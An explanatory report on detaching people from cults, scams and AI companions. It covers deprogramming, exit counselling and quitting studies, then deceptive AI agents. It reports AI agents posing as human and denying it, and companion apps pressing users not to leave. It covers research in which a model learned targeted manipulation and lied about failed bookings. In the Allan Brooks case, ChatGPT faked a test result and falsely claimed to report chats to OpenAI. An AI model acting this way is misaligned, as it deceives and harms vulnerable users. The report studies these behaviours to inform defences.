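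Deprogrammers continued to abduct people illegally until a failed attempt became too expensive. In January 1991, a mother in Washington State wanted to get her son Jason Scott out of a branch of the United Pentecostal Church, which she had once belonged to. A volunteer for the Cult Awareness Network, the largest American anti-cult organisation, put her in touch with the deprogrammer Rick Ross. Ross had succeeded with Scott's two younger brothers, who were minors, but Scott was 18. According to The Seattle Times' *Supreme Court Rules Against Anti-Cult Network* (1999), the deprogrammers held him for five days, until he escaped by pretending to accept their views.

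A criminal jury acquitted Ross, but a civil jury awarded Scott about $5 million for the violation of his religious civil rights. Ross's share was $3.4 million, according to Phoenix New Times' *Cult Expert Must Pay*. The network filed for bankruptcy in 1995. CESNUR's *The Crisis of the U.S. Anti-Cult Movement* reports that an appeals court upheld the verdict in April 1998, and that the network then owed $875,000 in actual damages and $1 million in punitive damages. Kent and Szimhart think the case almost certainly ended illegal deprogramming in North America.

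Scott's escape also shows why it is hard to tell whether a deprogramming has worked. Someone who will go free only after renouncing a belief has a good reason to renounce it even if they still believe it. The same problem could arise with a restriction order, because a person who wants their accounts back may learn to sound doubtful about the scammer.

### How many went back

Kent and Szimhart summarise a 1982 survey by the psychologist Michael Langone, who printed a questionnaire in a newspaper for people worried about cults. Ninety-four parents replied, and 62 of their children had been forcibly deprogrammed. Of those 62, 23 (37%) went back to the group, but six of them later left on their own, so about 73% were out by the time of the survey.

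Many people leave such groups without help, so this may be less of a success than it sounds. In *Stepping out of the Ivory Tower*, the sociologist Eileen Barker (2011) describes following more than 1,000 people who attended residential workshops of the Unification Church (the "Moonies") near London in 1979. Ninety per cent did not join, and most of those who did had left on their own within two years. A review of her book in The Spectator (1984) reports that 10% joined for more than a week and 4% were full-time members two years later, which means that about six in ten recruits had left by then.

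The two results are not directly comparable. A deprogramming took eight or nine days on average, while Barker's recruits had two years to leave. She also counted people from their first weeks, when many were probably still deciding, whereas parents had to find out about a group and plan an abduction before a deprogramming could start. In Langone's survey, those who had left had been members for about two years and four months on average, and those still inside for almost seven years. The people who stay longest are likely to be the hardest to reach, so the number of users who lose interest in an AI companion in the first month gives a wife little reason to expect the same of a husband who has believed in one for three years.

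Barker also writes that people who returned after an abduction were often "more fanatical than before" and much less likely to trust their parents. One possible reason is that groups had told members to expect persecution, a method like pre-emptive discrediting, and the family's actions confirmed the prediction. But the most committed members were probably also the most likely to resist a deprogrammer, and might have seemed fanatical anyway. In *Coercive persuasion (brainwashing), religious cults, and deprogramming* (1979), Ungerleider and Wellisch examined 50 current and former members, some of whom had returned after a deprogramming and some of whom had left. The subgroups they compared differed in how long members had belonged and in whether their parents were still married. Such differences make it hard to know how much the abduction itself contributed.

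### Who answered, and how they had left

Only about 6% of the roughly 1,500 parents who received the newspaper with Langone's questionnaire replied. Sixteen per cent of the deprogrammings they reported had led to lawsuits, a rate Langone thought was far too high to be typical. Parents with dramatic stories may have been more likely to reply. Only seven parents thought the deprogramming had done more harm than leaving their child in the group would have, but most of the parents were judging a decision they had made themselves.

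Studies of current members had the opposite problem, because people who answer with their leaders' approval may not feel free to complain. Langone points out in *Research on Destructive Cults* that one researcher got replies from everyone he approached at a meeting the Unification Church had organised. Other researchers posted 100 questionnaires to members of such groups and received none back.

Supporters of deprogramming relied on a survey by the writers Flo Conway and Jim Siegelman of more than 400 former members, 71% of whom had been deprogrammed, though not always after an abduction. Those who had been deprogrammed reported needing 14 months to recover, compared with 24 for the others. But they may also have had more help, since their families had already gone to great trouble to get them out. The sample was also unusual, since nearly half came from the Unification Church, and in a later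 survey covering 101 groups, only 13% of former members had been deprogrammed.

The way people leave a group also affects how they remember it. Barker's *Religious Movements* (1986) reviews several studies in which people who had been deprogrammed condemned their groups considerably more than those who had left on their own. Deprogrammers may have taught them to see their past this way, or parents may have abducted their children mainly from the worst groups. People who left by choice might also prefer to think that they had joined by choice.

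Former believers in a chatbot's claims may be just as open to influence. New members of the Human Line Project could learn a standard account of what happened from the stories they read. This makes chat logs valuable, because they record what the person and the chatbot wrote at the time.

### The dispute over "brainwashing"

Defenders of deprogramming, including several psychologists and psychiatrists, believed the groups had brainwashed their members. Recruiters hid which group they belonged to, then gradually cut recruits off from friends and family. They had recruits chant or pray for hours and explained the strange sensations that followed as spiritual experiences. On this view, members had lost the ability to choose, and abducting them restored it.

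Most sociologists disagreed with this theory. Dick Anthony objected in *The Fact Pattern behind the Deprogramming Controversy* that it left out people's own reasons for converting. Barker's figures are the best evidence on this side. Nine in ten people resisted the technique, so it can't be irresistible. Critics answered that it takes remarkable influence to turn even 4% of the visitors to a short workshop into full-time members.

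Both sides have a point. High turnover rules out a technique that works on nearly everybody, but manipulation could still work very well on a few people. Most people who receive a romance fraudster's first message ignore it, and we can't infer from that how freely the man with the nurse is choosing. Barker herself thought neither total control nor completely free choice was likely.

The dispute matters less for treatment than both sides assumed, because even if a group had manipulated someone into joining, captivity would not necessarily be the best way to get them out.

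### Why members leave by themselves

For *Leaving Cults* (1987), the sociologist Stuart Wright interviewed 45 people who had left three controversial groups without deprogramming and 45 who had stayed. He writes that a departure could begin when members spent time away from the group, formed a close relationship with one person that competed with their loyalty to the group, saw that its plan to change the world was failing, or were put off by leaders who broke their own rules. About two thirds of those who had left said they were wiser for the experience, and fewer than one in ten felt duped or brainwashed.

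The first of these reasons partly supports separation. Time away does seem to help people think, at least when nobody has forced it on them. A week's walking holiday with poor phone reception might help someone attached to a chatbot more than having their phone confiscated, because they would have nobody to resist.

Other ways of leaving are less available to an AI user. Two members of a religious group could fall in love and leave together, but the man with the nurse has no fellow believers. He also can't catch her behaving badly in private. He can only compare her messages with earlier ones or check her claims elsewhere.

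### How exit counselling works

By the early 1980s, some deprogrammers had found that talking to members often worked just as well without an abduction, and did less damage to the family if it failed. Exit counselling developed from these voluntary conversations.

A parent or spouse usually contacts a counsellor, who asks how the person has changed since joining the group. The intervention goes ahead only if there are signs that the group is harming them. Counsellors who don't know the group research it first. They then typically spend two days or more teaching relatives about the group and its methods of influence, and may also help them talk to each other better. The family then plans how to persuade the person to come to a meeting.

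At the meeting, the counsellor presents the person's membership as a problem for the whole family and asks the family to go through information together, such as the group's internal documents, news reports and videos. A former member often takes part, because they know the group's vocabulary and show that people can leave and do well. Many members are defensive at first, then begin to ask questions and add their own examples. The conversations can last three or four days, but the person can end them at any time. Some who leave the group then spend one to three weeks at a rehabilitation centre.

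In 1993, an Australian called Rick Larsen hired Szimhart and a colleague to talk to his wife, Helen. After more than 20 years of marriage, she had changed her name to Xanthe and moved over 2,000 miles away because of a small American group, Extra-Terrestrial Earth Mission. The intervention succeeded, and the couple wrote a book about it. But this is a single case, chosen by one of the counsellors, and Kent and Szimhart admit that researchers have "only the vaguest ideas" about what makes an intervention succeed. Nobody seems to have published a reliable success rate for exit counselling.

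Exit counsellors are also not always open with the member. Some arrive unannounced, or pretend to meet the member by chance at a social event and steer the conversation towards the group. Families should avoid staging such a meeting for someone attached to a deceptive AI agent. If the person found out, they would know their own family had deceived them, and the agent would seem honest by comparison.

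The open version could work well for someone like Dex's wife, who believes she communicates with spirits through ChatGPT. A counsellor could go through her chat logs with her, which are a much fuller record than most religious groups left behind, and a former believer from the Human Line Project could join them. The hardest part would be getting her to agree to a meeting. She could also ask ChatGPT about every point during breaks, so the family should ask her in advance to leave her phone in another room.

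### Leaving an abusive partner

People often return to someone who harms them, even when they know about the harm. Griffing and colleagues (2002), in *Domestic Violence Survivors' Self-Identified Reasons for Returning to Abusive Relationships*, interviewed 90 women in a shelter. About two thirds had previously left their partner and gone back, and continuing emotional attachment was an important reason. These women had left again by the time of the interviews, so going back had not prevented them from leaving later.

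Leaving can also be the most dangerous time. In *Risk Factors for Femicide in Abusive Relationships* (2003), Jacquelyn Campbell and colleagues compared 343 women who had survived abuse with 220 women whose partners or former partners had killed them. A woman's risk of being killed was about nine times as high when her abuser was highly controlling and the couple had separated after living together.

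A fraudster who runs a chatbot may threaten to publish a victim's intimate photographs when the victim stops replying. Losing the chatbot may also put a person in danger from despair, because it could be their main source of comfort. Domestic violence advocates deal with the risk of leaving by planning the departure before the abuser knows about it. They help the woman find somewhere to stay, put money and documents in a safe place, and decide whom to call.

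A family could prepare in a similar way before the man with the nurse cuts contact. They could secure his accounts, save the messages as evidence, and make sure somebody stays with him for the first few nights. They should decide how to react if he writes to the nurse again. A sister who has told him never to call if he goes back may not hear about it when he next has doubts.

### When a company ends the relationship

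A company can separate users from a companion chatbot by shutting it down or changing it. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) examines how people on five Reddit forums reacted to such losses. An AI model picked out about 86,500 posts that seemed to discuss the end or disruption of a bond with a chatbot, and the researchers analysed about 800 of them by hand.

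Many users thought of the companion as separate from the company's software. When an update changed the companion's behaviour, they believed the real one was still there, "trapped behind the Safety Layer" as one put it. They tried to rescue it by looking for ways around the restrictions or moving its personality to another service. One user kept loading saved conversations into chatbots, only for the companion to "glitch, and die again". The user called this an addiction and could not stop.

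Users who saw the loss as final were more likely to look back on the relationship and move on, though some moved on to another companion. Those who had ended it themselves seemed to find closure most easily. One set strict rules, including no last message and no replacement character, and said the most important thing was that "I did not stay alone in my own head with it". Leaving could still hurt even for people who chose it, and a married man who uninstalled an app because he was spending too much time with a fictional knight wrote that he felt empty and broken.

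These findings favour clear endings over ambiguous ones, but the study can't show that a clear ending causes people to move on. Someone who has already begun to let go may be more willing to call the loss final. People who chose to delete a companion were presumably more ready to leave than those who lost one overnight. The forum posts also exclude people who left quietly, and each post shows only one moment in what may be months of grief.

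Partial changes can be so upsetting partly because, unlike final losses, they might be reversed. In February 2023, Replika removed erotic role-play but kept the companions, and users described them as "lobotomized". They could still talk to the companion every day and hope to get the old one back. When the companion app Soulmate closed later that year, some users held digital funerals, which at least marked an end.

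In August 2025, OpenAI abruptly replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with GPT-5, then restored it for paying customers within days after users protested. It removed the model from ChatGPT again in February 2026. Lai (2026), in *"Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human"*, analysed 1,482 social media posts about the first withdrawal. Some people had built their work around GPT-4o, while others loved it as a companion. Having no choice helped turn their individual complaints into a collective protest.

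Attached users may have learned from the reversal that a companion could come back if they fought for it. That would make the second withdrawal harder to accept, though nobody seems to have tested this. One user in the study by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, who had an "AI family" in GPT-4o, worked out that each model was a different neural network and came to accept that the newer model's version of the family would have the same memories but not be "the same beings". A plain explanation of what the company has changed might therefore help some people stop searching for the original.

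None of this shows that a shutdown corrects false beliefs. A user who has lost contact with their companion but thinks a company has imprisoned it is as deceived as before.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest gentler endings, such as running the old and new models side by side for a while and having the companion acknowledge the coming change. They also sketched a companion in the form of a cloud, which users would know from the start was going to disappear. The researchers haven't tested these designs. They also recommend letting users export a record of the relationship, but the user who could not stop restoring a companion was using this kind of archive.

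### Quitting and starting again

Teenagers who try to leave Character.AI often describe deleting the app and then reinstalling it when they feel low. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2026) analysed 318 posts by users whose posts suggested they were 13 to 17. Fifteen described a relapse. These figures don't give a relapse rate, because many of the others had not tried to quit, and the researchers had searched for posts with words such as "addict" and "unhealthy". One teenager who had deleted the app still thought about the characters every day and wrote, "I feel like I abandoned them."

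In 40 posts, teenagers said they had realised how much the app was harming them, and in 18 they described using it less after they made friends, started a relationship or found other priorities. In another 17, they had lost interest because stricter filters made the conversations dull. A company can therefore weaken some users' attachment by making a chatbot less engaging, but in six posts teenagers described trying similar sites instead. All the posts date from before Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for under-18s, so they can't show how teenagers coped with it.

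What helps someone stay away may depend on what they used the chatbot for. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined 334 Reddit posts and comments by people who described their own use as addictive. It found 125 cases of immersive role-play, 86 of attachment to a chatbot companion, and 13 of compulsive questioning, in which people could not stop asking for information. In 79 entries, people said whether a way of quitting had helped.

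| What people tried | Kind of use | Helped | Did not help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting down, stopping or deleting the app | All | 13 | 15 |
| Similar activities without AI, or hobbies | Role-play | 18 | 1 |
| Making real connections | Companion | 4 | 0 |
| Making real connections | Role-play | 0 | 3 |

Simply stopping failed about as often as it worked. People who had used a chatbot for role-play did much better when they replaced it with a similar pleasure, such as writing stories, drawing, or role-playing with other people. Seeing friends helped everyone who had used a chatbot as a companion, but none of the role-players.

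The result for real connections comes from only seven people. If the kind of use made no difference, chance would still separate the four from the three this cleanly about once in 35 times, and the researchers looked at several strategies, which makes a chance result more likely. People may also be more willing to recommend a hobby that worked than to report one that didn't. The comparison between stopping and substituting is not quite fair either, because someone who takes up painting has usually also tried to use the chatbot less. Still, the results make sense, because a lonely person who deletes a companion is still lonely afterward.

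The app itself made leaving harder for at least some users. In 2025, Character.AI warned users on its account-deletion screen that they would lose "the love that we shared", which one user called manipulative. A regulator could require a neutral screen without restricting anything people say to their companions.

Few of the people in these studies seem to have been deliberately deceived, and many knew that their companion was a program. We can therefore learn much more from their experience about losing an attachment than about giving up a belief.

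### When to cut contact at once

No trial has compared sudden and gradual separation from a chatbot, but a good one has compared sudden and gradual quitting for cigarettes. *Gradual Versus Abrupt Smoking Cessation* (Lindson-Hawley et al., 2016) randomly assigned 697 smokers either to stop all at once on a set day or to cut down over the two weeks before it. Six months later, 22% of those who stopped all at once were still not smoking, compared with 15.5% of those who cut down first. All of the participants wanted to quit, and all received nicotine replacement and support from a nurse. The trial is a reason for a willing chatbot user to consider stopping on a single day, but not for a family to impose this on someone unwilling.

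Immediate separation is easiest to justify when a fraudster runs the agent and keeps asking for money or making threats. It is also justified when a chatbot encourages suicide, violence or the refusal of necessary medicine. In such an emergency, the person needs medical help and company the same day, since losing the chatbot could make them more desperate.

Even then, it is usually better to act on the agent than on the person. A messaging company can close the nurse's account without confining the man. The separation should also be as final as possible, because a companion that disappears and then returns gives the user a reason to wait for it the next time. The user should get an honest explanation of what happened and why.

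If there is no fraudster and no immediate danger, gradual withdrawal is often the better choice, particularly for someone who has no one else to talk to. They might first turn off the chatbot's memory, then keep the chatbot out of the bedroom, then spend a week away without it. They should choose an end date themselves, because otherwise the agent has unlimited time to talk them out of leaving. If they keep postponing the date, or the losses grow, the case for stopping at once becomes stronger.

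Someone also has to replace what the agent provided with something that suits the person. For the man with the nurse, that may mean company in the evenings. A role-player may need a writing group. Chad Nicholls, who thought he had made a discovery in AI, might have needed real work where other people valued his skills. Finding friends or a job takes longer than deleting an app, so a family with a few weeks to prepare should start there and deal with the phone last.

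## What changes when the deceiver adapts?

The man with the nurse may tell her everything his family says and does while they prepare, and the agent that writes as the nurse can change its approach. Human fraudsters adapt too. They have told bank customers in advance what each warning screen would show, and when Australian authorities began watching transfers to West Africa, fraudsters asked for money by other routes. Almost everything known about helping people detach comes from fraud victims like these or from members of religious groups. That evidence still applies if an AI agent only does the same things faster, but some of it is misleading if the agent's speed and low cost change which interventions work.

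### What is new about an AI agent

An AI agent can be available at any hour, use everything a victim has ever told it, take on another victim at very little cost, and answer a warning within seconds. Criminal groups already come close to constant availability and complete memory. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed five victims and 145 insiders from scam compounds in Southeast Asia, many of them forced to work there by traffickers. In the compounds' romance-baiting scams, workers build a friendship or romance over weeks of messages, then steer the victim into a fake investment. Several workers may share one persona. All 34 insiders interviewed about AI from late 2024 on said they used ChatGPT daily, and workers could paste in a victim's chat history to get a suitable reply.

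Cost makes a bigger difference. The compounds drop people who have little money, reply rarely or keep expressing doubts, because a worker's time is better spent on someone else. Suppose, for illustration, that a worker costs $60 a month per victim and the man has a 10% chance of paying $2,000 in the next month, so he is worth $200 to the fraudster. If his sister's warning cuts that chance to 1%, he is worth only $20 and the worker moves on, but an agent that costs $5 a month would still be profitable and would keep writing.

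A little doubt from a victim can make a human fraudster give up, even if the victim would have gone on talking. This may be why some people stopped paying after a warning letter, and an AI agent would have less reason to give up.

AI did not yet have this advantage when Gressel and colleagues did their interviews. Insiders said trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for access to commercial models, and none reported an AI that handled the whole trust-building stage alone. The researchers expect this to change as prices fall. But they expect people to keep the job of taking the money, which the compounds give to senior staff. Evidence about human fraudsters should therefore apply better to the payment stage than to the months of conversation before it.

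The speed of the deceiver's reply matters most when someone has just heard a good argument against it. A member of a religious group who began to doubt it during a weekend with her parents might not have heard the group's answer until she went back. Dex's wife can put each doubt to ChatGPT while he is still talking, so the evidence on exit counselling applies less well to her.

An agent that poses as a human has to give up some of its speed and availability. The agent Gressel and colleagues built for an experiment waited before replying and went offline overnight, partly to avoid looking like a machine. Companion apps and ChatGPT don't have this problem, because their users know they are talking to an AI.

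A sycophantic chatbot can adapt without a plan because each reply depends on the user's latest message. When Micky Small couldn't find the bench ChatGPT had described, the chatbot moved the meeting to another beach.

### The romance-baiting experiment

Gressel and colleagues tested whether an AI could build trust as well as a person. Participants, mostly from a university community, agreed to message two new contacts on WhatsApp for a week, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. They believed both were human, but one was an AI agent that ran mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The human partners came from the same university and had six hours of training. Both partners followed a plan based on real fraudsters' playbooks, kept the conversation to friendship, and on the seventh day asked the participant to install a harmless app.

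Of the 22 people who finished, about ten (46%) installed the app the AI suggested and about four (18%) installed the one the human suggested. Every participant dealt with both partners, so the strength of this result depends on how many people installed both apps. A difference this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time if all four who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, and about 18% of the time if none of them did.

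The apps also differed, since the AI recommended a productivity tool and the human partners recommended a puzzle. The human partners didn't have a fraudster's months of practice, and they weren't working under the threats of violence that drive trafficked workers. The experiment shows that an AI can win enough trust in a week for some people to do it a small favour, but not that it is better at this than a professional fraudster or that anyone would have sent it money.

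How the agent handled suspicion is more relevant to detachment. Some participants briefly wondered whether it was an AI, and nearly all of them decided it was human. One asked directly and accepted the agent's explanation that it was typing between work projects. When the agent forgot a participant's name or introduced itself twice, it apologised for being forgetful and the conversation continued. Asking an agent what it is seems useless. Gressel and colleagues gave three commercial models a human persona and asked each model five such questions, 20 times each, and none ever admitted to being an AI.

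After the week ended, the researchers told participants that one partner had been an AI, and 20 of the 22 correctly identified which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight. But participants still had to work out which partner it was, so they had probably noticed real differences and explained them away. By then a credible source had raised the possibility, and the agent could no longer respond. This suggests the man's sister has the best chance of getting him to listen when he can't consult the nurse. His task is harder than the participants', though, because he has no second partner to compare her with.

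### When the user says goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) measured how often companion apps try to stop people from leaving. An AI playing the user exchanged four messages with a companion and then said goodbye, 200 times on each of six popular apps. On five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of the replies to the goodbye were manipulative, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never replied this way, so a company can build a companion that doesn't manipulate people into staying.

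The researchers then tested these tactics on people. In one experiment, 1,161 adults talked to a companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye, and got either a neutral reply or a manipulative one. They could leave at once or carry on for up to ten minutes. In another, 1,137 people read a similar exchange on a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
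|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 46 |
| Hints at something left to say | 3.60 | 43 |
| Role-plays holding the user back | 1.59 | 74 |
| Presses the user for an answer | 1.46 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 48 |
| Claims to need the user | 0.93 | 70 |

The hint kept people talking longest without making them any more likely to want to quit. They stayed because they were curious, not because they enjoyed the conversation more. A company that tuned its companion to prolong conversations and reduce cancellations would probably end up with something like the hint, even if nobody intended to manipulate anyone. Users would also be less likely to complain about it than about open neediness.

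People who kept writing had not necessarily changed their minds. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued, three quarters of the participants repeated that they wanted to leave, and many seemed to reply out of politeness. They had known the companion for 15 minutes, so the experiment is weak evidence of how someone who has loved one for a year would respond. A simple way to avoid these tactics is to close the app without saying goodbye, as many people already do. In three collections of real chatbot conversations, users said goodbye in only 12% to 23%.

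A user with a longer attachment can face much more pressure. One of the 16 people Chen and Hiniker interviewed had spent several months with a companion on Character.AI that became possessive and insulted her. When she wanted to break up, it begged her to stay and threatened to kill itself, which scared her even though she knew it wasn't real. The relationship ended, but she was afraid to try another with an AI. The companion was based on a book character with a mental illness, so the threat may have come from role-play rather than from anything the company designed.

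Memory made other companions more convincing. One brought up small details its user had mentioned days earlier, which she took as a sign that it really cared. When another woman logged in after several years to look up old chats for the study, her companion told her it had missed her. A human fraudster would probably have moved on by then, but a companion can resume the relationship whenever a former user feels low and logs back in.

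Companions also competed with people in their users' lives. When one acted jealous of a woman's boyfriend, she started calling him her best friend instead. While she was visiting him, it sent her notifications asking why she was with someone else. Chen and Hiniker's participants volunteered, and most chose which parts of their chats to share, so these cases show what companions sometimes do but not how often.

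### Can a model learn to manipulate?

Developers can train a chatbot on its users' approval, for example by rewarding replies that get a thumbs-up. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what a model might learn from this. They repeatedly trained a small open-weight model, Llama 3 8B, on ratings from other language models playing the users. In one scenario, users told an AI therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and approved of replies that encouraged them. The model learned to give such replies within a few rounds of training.

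In a more realistic version of the experiment, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded inappropriate encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from details in their background and encouraged them, while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice. A relative who tries the chatbot from her own account may therefore see nothing wrong, so the user's own chat log is better evidence.

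The researchers had limited success preventing this. When they mixed in standard safety training, the therapist was nearly as harmful as before but did better on tests for sycophancy and toxicity. They also used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, which helped in some scenarios. In one, a booking assistant had learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. With the filter, it stopped lying and instead nudged users away from booking at all, which was harder to detect.

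Simulated users are a weak substitute for real ones. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that simulated users were more sycophantic than the models they talked to, while real users were less sycophantic. Williams and colleagues argue that their result holds even if only a small minority of real people reward harmful answers.

There is now real evidence for part of the result. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but users in a small trial liked it, so OpenAI released it. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within four days, so the update alone can't explain Small's weeks with Solara. Sharma and colleagues later found that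 even a model trained to reward helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes preferred replies that could distort a user's beliefs or choices.

It is well established that rewarding approval can make a chatbot more sycophantic, but the finding that a model can learn to single out susceptible users still comes from simulations. Researchers have begun to test for manipulation more directly. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures how often a model manipulates people and how well the manipulation works, in experiments in Britain, the United States and India. Tests like these could miss targeted manipulation if too few participants are susceptible to it.

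### Seven interventions against an agent that adapts

Nobody seems to have tested how a deceptive AI agent responds to a warning letter, a bank teller, a payment hold or a peer group. We have to infer its likely responses from the information it can get, which comes mostly from the user. A fraudster can also see whether the money arrives, and the company behind an AI companion can see when users leave.

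| Intervention | What the agent can learn | How it could respond | What remains beyond its reach | Does it depend on winning an argument? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning letter | The standard wording, perhaps in advance | Explain the letter away | Evidence about this case that it hasn't seen | Yes |
| Real-time disclosure | Which tactics set off a notice, if the user mentions it | Switch to tactics the detector misses | Software it doesn't control | Mostly |
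| Teller conversation | The questions, once the customer reports them | Prepare the customer better next time | A conversation without the phone | Yes, unless the bank can refuse the payment |
| Payment hold | That the money has not arrived, and when the hold ends | Wait, or suggest another route | The bank's decision | No |
| Family contact | What the user says about relatives | Portray them as jealous or controlling | Company in person | Only if relatives argue |
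| Peer group | Public stories, and what the user repeats | Discredit the members, or join under a false identity | Friendships with people who have left | Partly |
| Provider change | That its replies no longer work, if a fraudster runs it | Move to another model or service | The provider's control over its own model | No |

### Interventions that depend on winning an argument

An agent needs only one good reply to a standard letter and can use it on every recipient, even before the letter arrives (pre-emptive discrediting). Evidence from the victim's own case is harder for the agent to prepare for, but once the victim shows the agent the letter, it will reply long before a second letter can arrive with a response.

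A series of warnings may keep people suspicious longer than a single one. In simulated scam calls, *SCRIPTMIND* (2026) found that a one-off alert did not keep people suspicious throughout the call, while people who received AI warnings were the most suspicious in the call's fourth and fifth stages. Participants knew from the start that the call might be fraudulent, so real victims would probably be less suspicious. If the first warning is a letter, this would mean following up by phone within days, so that the victim hears more than the agent's side.

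Only real-time disclosure can keep up with the agent, which, as Smith and colleagues, who built DISARM, point out, can change its arguments from one message to the next. The cartoon dog that Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested did not have to deal with an adapting agent, because their chatbot manipulated people at set points whether or not the dog barked. An agent that could work out what triggered the alerts might become subtler, as the booking assistant did. The alerts should therefore come from separate software, and users should avoid pasting them into the chat. It may also help to watch for what a message asks for as well as how it sounds, because a fraudster's agent can keep changing its tone, but someone eventually has to ask for money.

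A teller can ask a question that nobody has prepared the customer for. This advantage lasts for only one visit, because the customer may repeat the question to the agent that evening. It ends sooner if the agent is listening through an earpiece or a phone on the counter. Checking the customer's story by phone is also risky. Ashraf (2026), in *Synthetic Trust Attacks*, predicts that as more organisations call back to verify requests, more fraudsters will intercept those calls and answer in a cloned voice. He has no data on this yet, but in January 2024 fraudsters persuaded a finance employee in Hong Kong to transfer about HK$200 million after a video meeting with fake colleagues. A teller who wants to check whether the nurse works at a hospital should look up the hospital's number rather than use one the customer provides.

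Relatives who argue with the man face the same problem as the teller every day. He can take each of their points to the agent and come back with an answer. They would do better to save their strongest evidence for a time when he is with them and doesn't have his phone.

### Interventions that do not

A payment hold works even if the agent has completely convinced the customer. The agent can persuade him to complain, to wait or to try another bank, but it can't release the money itself. Experience with human fraudsters is also most useful here, because senior criminals still run the payment stage. They will look for a way around the hold, as fraudsters already do.

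A provider can change a sycophantic chatbot or AI companion regardless of what the chatbot has told its users, but the change can still hurt them. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers who rely heavily on companions, quotes one user who had a panic attack after waking up to find the site unavailable. If the company profits from keeping users attached, the company is the deceiver that adapts.

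A provider has to find a fraudster's agent before it can stop it. Gressel and colleagues ran three companies' content filters on 250 artificial week-long romance-baiting conversations. OpenAI's filter flagged 18.8% of them, but only because it misclassified harmless content, and the other two were no better at detecting the scam. One of those two, Meta's Llama Guard 3, caught 97.6% of conversations about fake tax demands, which contain threats. Romance-baiting looks like friendship until the request for money, which may come from a person on another service. The researchers suggest looking at how a whole conversation develops, for example whether rapid intimacy leads to talk of investments. Victims' reports are also useful for this, because victims know how the conversation ended.

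The man's relatives can have dinner with him on the evenings when he usually writes to the nurse, and they don't have to win an argument to do it. The agent can tell him that his sister is jealous, but it can't sit with him in person. His family should assume that the agent will hear about everything they do, and prefer measures that work anyway, such as an alert to his sister about large payments that he has agreed to in advance.

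A peer group can change someone's mind without argument, much as a newspaper article about Allan Brooks did for James when he recognised his own experience in it. An agent could learn from published stories and tell its user in advance why the user's own case is different. A fraudster could also join a group and pose as a former victim, perhaps to sell a recovery service. The Human Line Project's video calls with applicants make such posing harder, but insiders told Gressel and colleagues that scam compounds routinely use face-swapping software on short video calls. Groups could ask new members to take part in several live meetings before exchanging private messages with anyone, and could forbid members from offering paid help.

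## Can a second AI help someone doubt the first?

Relatives, bank staff and peer groups can't answer a deceptive agent at every hour, but another AI could. Supporters argue that nothing else can match the agent's patience and speed. Critics fear that someone who depends on one chatbot would come to depend on a second. Allan Brooks's experience gives some support to both views. A second chatbot helped him out of his delusion, but he told NPR, in a report carried by Michigan Public, that "the cure is human connection".

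### How Allan Brooks got out

In May 2025, Brooks, a 47-year-old corporate recruiter near Toronto, watched a video about pi with his eight-year-old son and asked ChatGPT to explain the number. Over the next 21 days he spent about 300 hours talking to it. *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*, a New York Times article republished by the Indian news site DT Next, draws on the full transcript, in which Brooks wrote 90,000 words and ChatGPT more than a million.

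When Brooks remarked that mathematicians seemed to take a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world, ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". Eight hours after his first question, he asked whether he sounded delusional. ChatGPT answered that he was "not even remotely crazy" and listed people without formal degrees who had changed the world, including Leonardo da Vinci. The chatbot, which Brooks named Lawrence, told him that their new mathematics could break the encryption that protects payments, and that it had run a test to prove it. ChatGPT had written real programs for the test, but it faked the result when they made little headway.

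At ChatGPT's urging, Brooks warned security agencies in the United States and Canada. One government mathematician asked for proof, and nobody else replied. ChatGPT told Brooks that people were silent because the findings were so serious, and that a security agency was probably watching him.

Brooks asked ChatGPT more than 50 times whether any of this was real. He later sued OpenAI, and Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025) quotes some of the answers. ChatGPT denied being stuck in a "role playing loop" when he asked. When he reported that his brother thought he was manic, it replied that his brother hadn't been there "for the whole process". His best friend had come to believe the story too, so he was no check on it.

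The experts' silence still bothered Brooks, and he became less certain. He asked ChatGPT once more whether he had imagined it all, and it insisted that "the work is sound". Then he described the discoveries to Gemini, the Google chatbot he used at work. Gemini put the chance that they were real at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". Stunned, Brooks went back to ChatGPT, which defended the story at first and admitted only after a long exchange that none of it was true.

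Even then, ChatGPT kept deceiving Brooks. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) describes how Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, read the whole transcript and found that ChatGPT had repeatedly assured Brooks it was reporting the conversation to OpenAI for human review, which it had no way of doing. Brooks no longer believed in the mathematics but still relied on ChatGPT to tell him the truth about itself.

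It is hard to say how much Gemini helped. Brooks already had doubts, and he trusted Gemini from ordinary use. A psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the chat saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features, but Brooks's therapist did not think he was psychotic. Someone with a fixed delusion might have dismissed Gemini's answer, as Brooks had dismissed his brother's.

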